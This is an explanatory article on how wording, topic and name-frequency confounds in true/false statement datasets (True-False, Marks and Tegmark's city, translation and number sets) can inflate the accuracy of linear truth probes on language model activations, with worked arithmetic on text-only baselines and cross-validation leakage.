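# Wording and topic as confounds in the true/false datasets used to train truth probes

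## Truth probes and the cues that can stand in for truth

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input and labels the statement the model has just processed as true or false. Language models output falsehoods, sometimes when other evidence suggests that they have the right information. A working probe would offer a check that does not depend on what the model writes. It would also be evidence that models keep track of truth.

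A truth probe is trained on statements labelled true or false. If the true statements also differ from the false ones in vocabulary or subject, the probe can score well by tracking that difference instead of truth. A property other than truth that correlates with the label is called a confound. Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy of published truth probes comes from confounds, and the answer varies by dataset.

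"Truth" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *The Geometry of Truth*, whose datasets later studies have reused, Marks and Tegmark (2023) restrict it to the factuality of simple declarative statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They exclude answers to questions, insincere opinions and obedience to an instruction to lie. They also do not try to distinguish true statements from widely believed ones.

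### From a statement to a vector

A language model first splits a statement into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a fixed table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and another step then transforms each vector separately. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so it computes 320 hidden states for a ten-token statement. A truth probe normally reads one of them.

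Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow earlier work in reading the final token, which in their datasets is always a full stop. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark supported a similar choice with an experiment. They copied hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checked whether the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". The copies that had this effect included those over the statement's last word and closing punctuation.

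The final punctuation is a safer place to read the hidden state than the last word. Marks and Tegmark found that hidden states over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" formed one group whether true or false. Reading at the full stop weakens this effect but does not remove it, because a vector that summarises a statement can encode its words and subject as well as anything the model has computed about it. As for the layer, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers in every model and dataset it covers.

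### Training the probe

The recipe is short: collect statements with true/false labels, run each through the model, record one token's vector at one layer, fit a classifier on most of the statements (80% is common) and score it on the rest. Write $h_i$ for the vector of statement $i$, $y_i$ for its label (1 for true, 0 for false) and $\mu$ for the mean of the training vectors. A logistic-regression probe computes

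$$p_i = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true. Training looks for the weight vector $w$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big].$$

The probe outputs "true" when $p_i$ is greater than one half, which happens when $h_i$ is on the side of $\mu$ that $w$ points towards. Poulis and colleagues call $w$ the truth direction at that layer.

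Marks and Tegmark introduced an alternative that needs no optimisation, the mass-mean probe. Its direction runs from the mean of the false statements' vectors, $\mu^-$, to the mean of the true ones, $\mu^+$:

$$\theta_{mm} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_i = \sigma\big(\theta_{mm} \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big).$$

For held-out statements from the same dataset, they use a corrected version, $\sigma\big(\theta_{mm}^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h_i - \mu)\big)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors after subtracting each class's mean. The correction gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. They use the uncorrected version on other datasets.

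The two methods can disagree when the model encodes truth along one direction and an irrelevant feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference from the irrelevant feature, while the plain mass-mean direction still points along the truth direction. Mass-mean has this advantage only if the irrelevant feature is equally common among true and false statements, and a confound is more common in one group than the other.

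### Why high accuracy counts as evidence

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a language model's hidden states represent truth because doing so helps the model predict the next token, which is what it is trained to do. For example, a correction is a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth", while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a statistical version of this argument in which falsehoods tend to occur near other falsehoods, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. In a corpus of annotated news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected if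 the labels were independent. The annotators labelled events rather than whole statements, so this figure is a proxy for how often false statements occur together.

According to the argument from accuracy, nothing in the form of "The city of Paris is in France" marks it as true, so labeling it correctly takes some knowledge of geography. A linear probe is a single weighted sum, which is too simple to learn much geography from a thousand examples. If it still gives the right labels for cities that were absent from its training set, the language model must have already computed whether the statements are true and stored the result in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Azaria and Mitchell always tested their classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on a topic excluded from its training. Its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, on statements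 of which half were true.

A truth probe's accuracy can be evidence that it detects truth only if the wording of the statements does not reveal the label. Scoring the probe on a random held-out fifth of the data does not test this, because a cue that separates the training statements will also separate the held-out ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses an imaginary score of 87.8 to make the general point that a score can't be called high or low without something to compare it with.

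### Words, topics and names

A lexical confound is a confound in the words or characters of the statement. For example, in a dataset of 500 true and 500 false sentences about animals, "never" might occur in 200 of the false sentences and 10 of the true ones. A probe that labels a sentence false whenever it contains "never" and true otherwise would be 69% accurate.

A topical confound is a difference in subject matter between the true and false statements. If the true statements come from a chemistry textbook and the false ones from celebrity gossip, a probe that detects chemistry scores perfectly, even if no single word recurs across the statements.

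Entity frequency is how often a named person, place or thing occurs, either in the dataset or in the model's training text. Suppose that, in a set of claims about who wrote which novel, the true claims name famous novelists, with twenty claims each, and the false ones name obscure novelists, with one claim each. A classifier can memorise the famous names because they recur in the dataset. The model has also processed those names far more often in its training text than the obscure ones, and its hidden states may reflect that difference. A probe could then use the difference to label claims about a novelist missing from the probe's own training set. A classifier that works from the statements' text alone has no access to this cue. Frequency does leave some trace in a model. Azaria and Mitchell note that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length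 and how frequent its tokens are.

The mass-mean formula shows how such a cue gets into a probe. Suppose each hidden state is a sum, $h = t\,\theta_t + c\,\theta_c + \text{noise}$, where $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $c$ is $+1$ where the cue is present and $-1$ where it is absent. If the noise averages out, then

$$\theta_{mm} = 2\,\theta_t + (\bar c^{+} - \bar c^{-})\,\theta_c,$$

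with $\bar c^{+}$ and $\bar c^{-}$ the average cue values among true and false statements. Let the cue occur in 75% of the true statements and 25% of the false ones. The averages are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the direction comes out as $2\theta_t + \theta_c$, a blend of truth and cue. In a model with no truth direction at all ($\theta_t = 0$), the same procedure yields a pure cue detector that is right about 75% of the time. Balance the cue across the two classes and its term vanishes.

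### Three claims that are easy to run together

A critic of truth probes might make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a classifier can predict the label from the statement's text, that the probe relies on the same cue as the classifier, or that the model has no representation of truth.

The claim that text predicts the label is informative only if it refers to a classifier with no outside knowledge, such as one that counts words. Anyone with an atlas can label the city statements by reading them, and a model's hidden states cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text.

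Even if such a classifier succeeds, the probe may not have used the cue, because the cue is faint in the hidden state that the probe reads or because truth is much more prominent there. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives an example. On Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y"), a classifier that used only short runs of words and characters reached 97% to 99%. But Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on the two number datasets together, labelled statements about Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while Garg's text classifier, trained on the same number sentences, got 49%. Number words don't help with translations, so the probes had learned something else, though not necessarily truth. Marks and Tegmark report that truth in the translation dataset correlates at 0.95 with the probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the statement,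 so a probe for plausible text would also have done well there.

A probe's reliance on a cue does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can use a cue even when the concept has its own coordinates and separates the classes perfectly, so that the cue adds nothing to accuracy. Their proof concerns a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. This classifier still puts weight on the cue if the cue also separates the classes among the examples nearest the boundary.

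A two-dimensional example shows why. The first coordinate represents truth and the second represents the cue, with true statements at $(1,1)$ and false ones at $(-1,-1)$. A boundary that uses only truth lies at distance 1 from each group. A boundary that uses both coordinates equally lies at distance $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so a classifier that maximizes this distance uses both. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when training continues long enough on separable data, and truth-probe data usually are separable. Marks and Tegmark's larger-than dataset has 1,980 statements, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 3.1 8B hidden state. With fewer examples than coordinates, a flat boundary can nearly always fit any labelling.

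So a probe can rely on wording, and fail when the wording changes, even if the model does represent truth. Once such a cue is confirmed, the probe's accuracy is no longer evidence for that representation. Garg makes the same distinction for probes that read a user's age or education from a conversation. The wording predicted these attributes about as well as the probes did, so Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a model of the user, but leaves open whether it does.

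### An older worry: learning the task itself

Researchers who probed for grammar met a related problem before truth probes became common. With enough training data, a flexible classifier can learn the task from the labels, using the hidden state only to identify the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training a second probe to predict it. Because the tags are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

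Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On hidden states from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, presents selectivity as a baseline for interpreting probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had already criticised the method, objecting that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser and that the task hardly resembles language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag.

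Truth probes pose a more basic difficulty for control tasks. Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. A statement typically occurs once in a dataset, so a probe trained on random labels for each statement learns nothing that applies to held-out data and will score about 50%. Random labels also remove the correlation between wording and label, which is the confound at issue. The "never" probe described above would therefore have a selectivity of 19 points even though it does not detect truth.

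A useful control has to preserve the link between the suspected cue and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at earlier positions in the reasoning, so one of its controls shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For city statements, the equivalent control would shuffle labels only among statements that name the same country.

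To assess whether the true/false label is predictable without a language model, researchers reason about what words can reveal, inspect the datasets, and train classifiers on the text alone. To find out what a probe relies on, they train probes on input embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) and on early layers, test probes on statements with other topics or wording, and build datasets that separate truth from familiarity and plausibility. They come closest to testing whether a model represents truth when they intervene on hidden states or study models trained on artificial text in which they control what is true.

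## When words alone can reveal a statement's truth value

The simplest text classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a statement and outputs "true" if the total is above a threshold. It learns the weights from labelled statements, its only source of knowledge. Its input is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the word order. For a dataset with a fixed sentence template, simple arithmetic gives the best performance this classifier can achieve.

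### City facts

Two cities and two countries give four statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France":

| | France | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | true | false |
| **Hanoi** | false | true |

The other words are the same in all four statements, so only the city and the country can make the scores differ. Write $s$ for the weight of a word and $b$ for the threshold that the city and country weights together must exceed. The two true statements have the same total score as the two false ones, because both totals contain each name once:

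$$[s(\text{Paris})+s(\text{France})]+[s(\text{Hanoi})+s(\text{Vietnam})]=[s(\text{Paris})+s(\text{Vietnam})]+[s(\text{Hanoi})+s(\text{France})].$$

To label all four correctly, the classifier would need both scores on the left to be above $b$ and neither score on the right to be above it. The left side would then be greater than $2b$ and the right side would not, which is impossible because they are equal. The classifier can therefore get at most three of the four right. It gets three right if "Paris" and "France" have a weight of 1, the other two names have a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1.5. It then mislabels only the statement about Hanoi and Vietnam.

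The equation also implies that a classifier trained on any three of the statements will mislabel the fourth if it fits those three correctly. Suppose it has correctly fitted the two true statements and "Paris is in Vietnam". The scores of the true statements add up to more than $2b$, so by the equation the scores of the false statements do too. "Paris is in Vietnam" scores at most $b$, so "Hanoi is in France" must score more than $b$, and the classifier labels it true.

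This pattern of labels is known as exclusive-or. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) makes the stronger claim that any machine-learning method trained on three of the four exclusive-or examples will always mislabel the fourth. The equation proves this for additive scores. A more flexible method could label the fourth example correctly, though the other three provide no evidence for that label.

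Using n-grams (runs of adjacent words) instead of single words doesn't help much. In "Paris is in France", two words separate the city from the country, so an n-gram must be four words long to contain both names. A score built from single words and adjacent pairs still adds a city part to a country part, so it has the same limit as a score built from single words alone. A four-word n-gram or a decision tree can represent the combination of Paris and France, but that combination appears in only one statement in the dataset. Learning it doesn't help classify a held-out statement about Lima, because the classifier would need to get that geographical knowledge from another source.

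The limit also applies to a linear probe on the average of a statement's input embeddings, since that average is a sum with one term per token. It does not apply to hidden states from later layers, where the model may have combined the city with the country, so city statements are a reasonable test for a truth probe.

Marks and Tegmark built the real dataset, which has more than four statements, in a similar way. Each city occurs in one true statement and one false one, so the city's name alone does not reveal whether a statement is true. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so that statements ending in "China" would not be mostly true. A small imbalance can remain, because a Chinese city cannot have China as its false country. If a fifth of the cities were Chinese and every other country had a small share, about 56% of the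 statements that mention China would be true.

### Number comparisons

The truth of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" depends on a sum, unlike that of "Paris is in France", although both statements consist of two names and a relation between them. "$x$ is larger than $y$" is true exactly when $x-y$ is positive. If a classifier's input distinguishes the first number from the second, it can compute this difference by weighting each number word by its value in the first position and by the negative of its value in the second.

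Marks and Tegmark's larger-than dataset uses the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Each of the five tens words ("fifty" to "ninety") combines with nine units words, giving 45 numbers. Pairing each number with every other in both orders gives $45\times44=1{,}980$ statements, which matches the size of the dataset. The share of these statements that a bag of words can label depends on text-processing details that might seem trivial.

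If the software converts everything to lower case, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" produce the same bag of words, although only the second is true. Any classifier that receives only this bag, however complicated, must give both statements the same label. It therefore gets exactly one statement in each such pair right, or 990 of the 1,980 statements.

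Keeping the capital letters changes the result, because the first word of each statement is capitalized. If the software also splits words at hyphens, the bag for the first statement contains "Sixty" and "seventy", and the capital shows that the number in the sixties came first. Comparing the tens words is then enough to label every statement whose numbers have different tens.

The statements whose numbers share a tens word are harder. There are five tens words, with $9\times8$ ordered pairs each, which makes 360 statements. "Sixty-one is larger than sixty-four" and its reversal both contain "Sixty", "sixty", "one" and "four", so the bag does not show which unit belongs to which number, and the classifier gets half of these statements right. Its best possible accuracy is therefore

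$$\frac{1{,}620+180}{1{,}980}=\frac{10}{11}\approx0.91.$$

Adjacent word pairs supply the missing information. In lower-cased text, "than seventy" identifies the tens word of the second number, so it does the job that the capital letter did. It is no use when both numbers are in the seventies. The pair "one is" settles those cases, because it identifies the units word of the first number. A sum of weights can use both kinds of pair to calculate $x-y$ exactly:

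- each tens word gets its value as its weight (70 for "seventy"), and the pair "than" plus that word gets minus twice the value ($-140$);
- each units word gets minus its value ($-1$ for "one"), and the pair made of that word plus "is" gets twice the value ($+2$).

For sixty-one and seventy-four, the tens contribute $60+70-140=-10$ and the units contribute $-1-4+2=-3$. The total is $-13$, which equals $61-74$, so the classifier correctly labels the statement false.

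| Text features | Most statements a classifier can label correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-cased words | 990 | 0.50 |
| Words with capitals, split at hyphens | 1,800 | 0.91 |
| Words with capitals, hyphenated words kept whole | 1,980 | 1.00 |
| Lower-cased words split at hyphens, plus adjacent pairs | 1,980 | 1.00 |

A researcher can easily end up in the first row by accident. According to the scikit-learn manual page *sklearn.feature extraction.text.TfidfVectorizer*, this popular Python library's text-processing tool treats punctuation as a separator by default, so "sixty-one" becomes two words. An older edition of the page also lists lower-casing as a default. A single-word baseline with these settings would score no better than chance on the number statements, and a reader might wrongly conclude that their wording doesn't reveal whether they are true. Garg's scores of 97% to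 99% on the two number datasets came from features that included word pairs.

The classifier has learned the right rule, so "confound" is a slightly odd term here. It learned the order of fourteen number words from about 1,600 labelled examples, and that order determines whether the statements are true. But a linear probe can also learn the order from the labels, as long as the hidden state encodes the two numbers and which came first. High accuracy on held-out number statements is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

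Adding the smaller-than statements makes the task harder for a text classifier. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" is true, so number weights that work for one relation give the wrong labels for the other. Reversing the numbers in both gives four statements with the same structure as the city problem, where the order of the numbers corresponds to the city and the relation word to the country. Adjacent word pairs don't help, because none contains both a number word and "larger" or "smaller". An additive score that doesn't use longer runs of words can label at most 75% of the combined dataset correctly. Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on this combination, which is a better test than either dataset alone.

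### Topics with unequal shares of true statements

Simple arithmetic also gives the size of a topical confound. Suppose a classifier knows only the topic of each statement. It has to give every statement on a topic the same label, and the best choice is whichever label is more common there. If topic $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the dataset and a fraction $q_k$ of its statements are true, the highest possible accuracy is

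$$A=\sum_k s_k\max(q_k,\,1-q_k)=\frac12+\sum_k s_k\left|q_k-\frac12\right|.$$

The second form shows that each topic adds to the accuracy in proportion to its size and its distance from an even split. Deviations in opposite directions do not cancel. If one topic has 70% true statements and another of equal size has 30%, the dataset would pass a check of its overall balance, because half of its statements are true, but a topic-only classifier would still be 70% accurate.

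$A$ depends on how finely one divides the topics. Suppose half of the statements about animals are true, so the topic "animals" is useless as a cue. If half of these statements are about mammals, of which 80% are true, and the other half are about insects, of which 20% are true, a classifier that can tell mammals from insects gets 80% of them right. Dividing a topic can raise $A$ but never lower it. Balancing labels within broad topics therefore doesn't rule out a cue from narrower ones. A language model's hidden states probably distinguish topics much more finely than any list of categories a dataset's authors would write.

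The formula overestimates accuracy when topics contain few statements. With one statement per topic, it gives an accuracy of 100%, which is meaningless because the classifier would have to know each label in advance. If coin flips decided the labels and each topic had ten statements, the more common label would cover about 62% of a topic on average. The excess over 50% is due to chance and would not help classify new statements. The formula therefore gives a reliable estimate only if the true rates come from topics with many statements, or if the researcher chooses each topic's label on one part of the data and measures accuracy on another.

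A researcher who knows the topics can easily lower topic-only accuracy, $A$, to one half by including equal numbers of true and false statements in each topic. A probe that had relied only on topic would then score 50%.

### How a balanced word can push accuracy below one half

When a small dataset is balanced by topic or by word, a random split can leave the training and test sets with opposite imbalances. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. If the training set gets all five true statements and three false ones, both test statements are false. A classifier that has learned to associate "India" with truth gets both wrong.

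The opposite split has the same result. If the training set has three true and five false statements, the classifier associates "India" with falsehood and labels both test statements false, though both are true. The split is uneven with probability 4/9, and the classifier then gets nothing right. Otherwise, the training set has four of each and the classifier has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore $\frac{5}{9}\times\frac12$, or about 28%.

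This happens because the total number of true statements is fixed, so any surplus in the training set leaves a deficit in the test set. If both sets were independent samples from a very large collection, a surplus in one would not predict a surplus or deficit in the other, and the classifier would average 50%. The effect shrinks as the word becomes more common. For a word that occurs $n$ times, with equal numbers of true and false statements and a fifth of them in the test set, a classifier that relies on the word alone has an accuracy of roughly $0.5 - 0.8/\sqrt{n}$. This is about 42% for a hundred occurrences and 49% for ten thousand.

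Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe the general form of the effect. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a classifier on every example except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each example in turn. With $N$ examples and an average label of $\mu$, leaving out an example with label $y_j$ changes the average training label to

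$$\mu_{-j}=\frac{\mu N-y_j}{N-1}.$$

Leaving out one example shifts the average training label toward the opposite label. A classifier that has found no useful pattern tends to predict something close to that average, so its prediction for each left-out example shifts toward the wrong label. *The Same Analysis Approach (2017)*, on pitfalls in brain imaging, describes the extreme case, in which a classifier that always predicts the more common training label scores 0% under leave-one-out cross-validation on a balanced dataset.

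This also affects ordinary classifiers, by varying amounts. Austin and colleagues generated random features and random labels, so a fair test would give an average AUROC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression, the usual choice for truth probes, averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Larger test sets reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. A rule designed to exploit the training average reached a perfect AUROC when one example was held out, and still averaged 0.55 when 100 of 250 to 300 examples were held out.

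The city statements have an extreme form of the India problem, because each city has one true statement and one false one. When "Baghdad is in Iraq" is in the training set and "Baghdad is in China" is in the test set, anything the classifier has learned about the word "Baghdad" favors the wrong label. With a random 80/20 split, a test statement has its partner in the training set about 80% of the time. A classifier that used only city names would get all of those wrong and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 10%. Real text classifiers spread their weights over many features, and the effect is much weaker. Garg measured 46% accuracy on the city statements, with a confidence interval that includes 50%.

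A score below 50% can also come from the structure of the task. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a naïve Bayes classifier (which treats each feature as separate evidence for a label) was tested on three artificial datasets. Its accuracy was always above 50% on training data but never above 50% on held-out data, and it scored 0% under leave-one-out. The same combination in a truth dataset would suggest that the classifier found patterns in the training statements that reverse in the test statements, as additive scores do on exclusive-or.

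A text classifier can score 46%, below chance, even when the wording contains a real cue, because the split can pull its accuracy down. If wording alone would give 54% on fresh statements and the split lowers accuracy by four points, the measured accuracy is 50% and the dataset looks clean. Austin and colleagues found losses of this kind on 49 real benchmark datasets, none of them about truth. The median AUROC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when they removed one training example with the opposite label for each example they held out, which keeps the training average constant. When the text classifier is well below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of calculating a probe's share of the headroom.

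The usual precaution of giving the training and test sets the same overall share of true statements does not fix the India example. The shares have to match among the statements that mention India, and no split can do that for every word at once. Keeping related statements in the same set is more practical. If both Baghdad statements are in one set, the classifier never has to label one after training on the other, and the same goes for a number comparison and its reversal. But this can also hide a real imbalance. If 70% of the India statements were true and every India statement went into the test set, a text classifier could not learn the cue. Counting the true and false statements for each common word avoids this problem because it requires no split.

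## How the true/false datasets were built

For the standard truth-probe datasets, it is mostly unknown how many true and how many false statements contain a given word. But the papers that introduced these datasets describe how the false statements were made, and these descriptions show which cues to the label are possible. A dataset contains such a cue if a word or name occurs more often with one label, if the share of true statements varies by topic, or if true statements mention better-known people and places than false ones do.

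### True-False: facts taken from tables

Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset called True-False to test their classifier on held-out topics. It has 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612).

The sentences for every topic except scientific facts came from a table that listed each item's properties. The company table, for example, covered the top 200 firms in a *Forbes* ranking. A true sentence gives one of an item's properties, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". A false sentence replaces the correct value with the value from a randomly chosen row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two values were the same, another row was drawn.

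This procedure gives every true sentence a false partner with the same subject and template. The company sentences average six per firm, and if half of a firm's sentences are true, a probe can't use the firm's name or fame to tell which ones. According to Garg, the company sentences are evenly split between true and false. The exact split for the other topics is unknown.

The values are harder to balance than the subjects. Let $p_v$ be the share of true statements with value $v$. An item whose true value is $u$ gets $v$ as its false value with probability $p_v/(1-p_u)$, because the draw excludes $u$. Adding this up over all items gives the expected share of true statements among those that mention $v$:

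$$q_v=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{p_u}{1-p_u}}.$$

If all values are equally common, the sum is 1 and $q_v$ is one half. Atomic numbers meet this condition because each element has a different one. If one value is much more common than the others, it becomes a cue to whether a statement is true.

For example, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses 164 sentences from True-False about the classes of animals, such as "The giant anteater is a fish". The real share of each class is unknown, but suppose that 60% of the animals are mammals and that four other classes have 10% each. Sentences that call an animal a mammal would then be true 69% of the time, and sentences that name any other class 35% of the time. A classifier that used only the named class would be 67% accurate.

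Some of the false sentences may also be true by accident. A replacement value is drawn again if it matches the original, but this does not catch a differently worded value that also applies, as "forest" and "woodland" might for the same animal. Azaria and Mitchell describe human checks only for the scientific facts. Other false sentences are absurd, such as one that says the whale has a long snout, large ears and the ability to dig up termites. A probe could classify this sentence as false by detecting that its parts do not belong together.

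For the scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. For example, replacing "cloudy" with "clear" made "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" false. They dropped the 48 facts that either of two annotators questioned. Because each pair shares a subject, broad topics should be close to balanced between true and false statements, but the words ChatGPT used to reverse the facts may not be. If it often added "never" or changed "helpful" to "harmful", those words would predict falsehood, but how often it did this is unknown. The pairing is also incomplete in the version that Bürger and colleagues use, which has an odd number of statements (561).

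### Why Marks and Tegmark made new datasets

Marks and Tegmark described the True-False statements as confusing. They wanted to find out whether models represent truth in the same way across topics and sentence structures, not how many facts a model knows. If a model failed to understand a statement, the results would have been hard to interpret. They therefore limited their curated datasets to simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were very likely to understand.

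Each curated dataset has one template and one topic, and both vary between datasets. Within a dataset, therefore, neither the template's words nor the broad topic can predict the label. Any cue has to come from the words that fill the template's slots or from narrower topics within the broad one.

Curation did not remove every controversial statement. One of the example statements is that Sevastopol is in Ukraine, which is labeled "true". Most countries agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it as its own.

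### City statements

The city dataset has 1,496 statements about 748 cities. Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants from GeoNames, a geographical database. They kept only cities in widely recognised countries and left out those that shared a name with another on the list. They also left out city-states, which removed statements like "The city of Singapore is in Singapore", where the repeated name gives away the answer. A name like "Mexico City" has the same problem, but they do not mention a filter for such names.

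They drew false countries by frequency so that naming a common country would not be a sign that a statement was true. With 100 countries and a fifth of the cities in China, choosing evenly from the wrong countries would put China in 20% of the true statements but only 0.8% of the false ones. About 96% of the statements that mention China would then be true, compared with 56% under the rule they used.

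The rule is nearly the same as the one in True-False. Copying the country from a randomly chosen row of a table of cities also draws each country in proportion to how often it appears in the table.

Because each city appears in one true and one false statement, the true statements do not mention better-known cities than the false ones. Countries are also close to balanced. This controls for how often each name appears in the dataset and in the model's training text, but not for how often two names appear together. Baghdad and Iraq presumably occur together in training text far more often than Baghdad and China. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of the city statements and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to them, which is one reason they added a dataset of likely and unlikely non-factual text.

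Randomly drawn false countries also tend to be far from the right one. Rejecting "Baghdad is in China" requires only the information that Baghdad is in the Middle East, so the dataset mostly tests rough geographical knowledge. "Baghdad is in Iran" would be a harder test, but random draws rarely produce a country so close to the right one.

### Translations

The translation dataset has 354 statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false. Marks and Tegmark gave half of the Spanish words their correct translation and the other half a random English word from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted ambiguous examples by hand. By Garg's figures, about 51% of the remaining statements have the more common label.

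Each Spanish word appears in only one statement, whereas each city appears in more than one, so only chance balances the Spanish words between true and false statements. With 354 statements, chance leaves noticeable differences. If 60 of the words were verbs, for example, anywhere from 37% to 63% of their statements could easily be true. An English word can appear in both true and false statements, since it may be the correct translation of one Spanish word and a random wrong translation of another.

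Grammar provides a cue that doesn't depend on how often any word occurs. The dataset's English translations of verbs start with "to", as in "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'". Correct translations always pair verbs with verbs, but random ones often pair a verb with a non-verb. If a fifth of the words were verbs, 32% of the false statements would contain such a mismatch. A rule that rejected mismatched pairs and accepted all others would be 66% accurate. Applying it would require the ability to recognise Spanish verb endings, but no knowledge of what any Spanish word means.

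Spelling could also help a probe tell correct translations from incorrect ones. "Imaginar" looks like "imagine", and a random translation is unlikely to resemble the Spanish word as closely. The number of words with such look-alikes is unknown.

### Number comparisons

The two number datasets include every ordered pair of their numbers, so the false statements need no sampling and exactly half of the statements are true. Marks and Tegmark chose the range from fifty-one to ninety-nine to make their plots easier to read. The original 13-billion-parameter Llama model represented the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty, so differences in size would have dominated the plots if small numbers had been included.

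Each number occurs in 44 true and 44 false statements, so counting number words by label would not reveal that their order is a cue to the label. For example, every statement that begins "Ninety-nine is larger than" is true, and every statement that ends in "larger than ninety-nine" is false.

### Negated and combined statements

To make the negated datasets, Marks and Tegmark inserted "not" into every city and translation statement, which reverses each label. "Not" appears in every statement of a negated dataset and in no statement of the original, so it does not predict the label in either one, or in the two combined if each is half true. Negation also reverses the correlation between truth and the log probability from Llama 2 70B, which was $-0.63$ for the negated city statements and $-0.89$ for the negated translations.

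Two further datasets, of 1,500 statements each, join city statements with "and" or "or". If half of the component statements were true, only a quarter of the "and" statements would be. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each component to be true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, because

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt2}=\frac12.$$

Each part of an "or" statement has a $1-1/\sqrt2$ chance of being true, about 29%, so that both parts are false half of the time. The two parts are drawn independently, so the truth of one does not predict the truth of the other.

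The "and" statements are balanced between true and false, but their components repeat. The 3,000 components come from only 1,496 city statements. About 880 are false, and these come from 748 false city statements, so many false components must occur more than once. An "and" statement with a false component is always false. After a random split, a probe that had memorised "Baghdad is in China" during training would therefore correctly label a test statement containing it as false, even if the other component was new.

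Bürger and colleagues extended this scheme to five more topics, with 500 statements per dataset. For most topics, their "or" statements give two possible answers for a single subject, as in "Korla is in Azerbaijan or in Russia". Exactly one answer is right in the true statements, and neither is right in the false ones.

### Company statements

Marks and Tegmark also adapted three datasets from other projects, which they call "uncurated" datasets, to test whether their findings held for less tidy text. The smallest has 1,200 sentences about companies and comes from True-False. The sentences follow several templates, including ones for a firm's headquarters and line of business.

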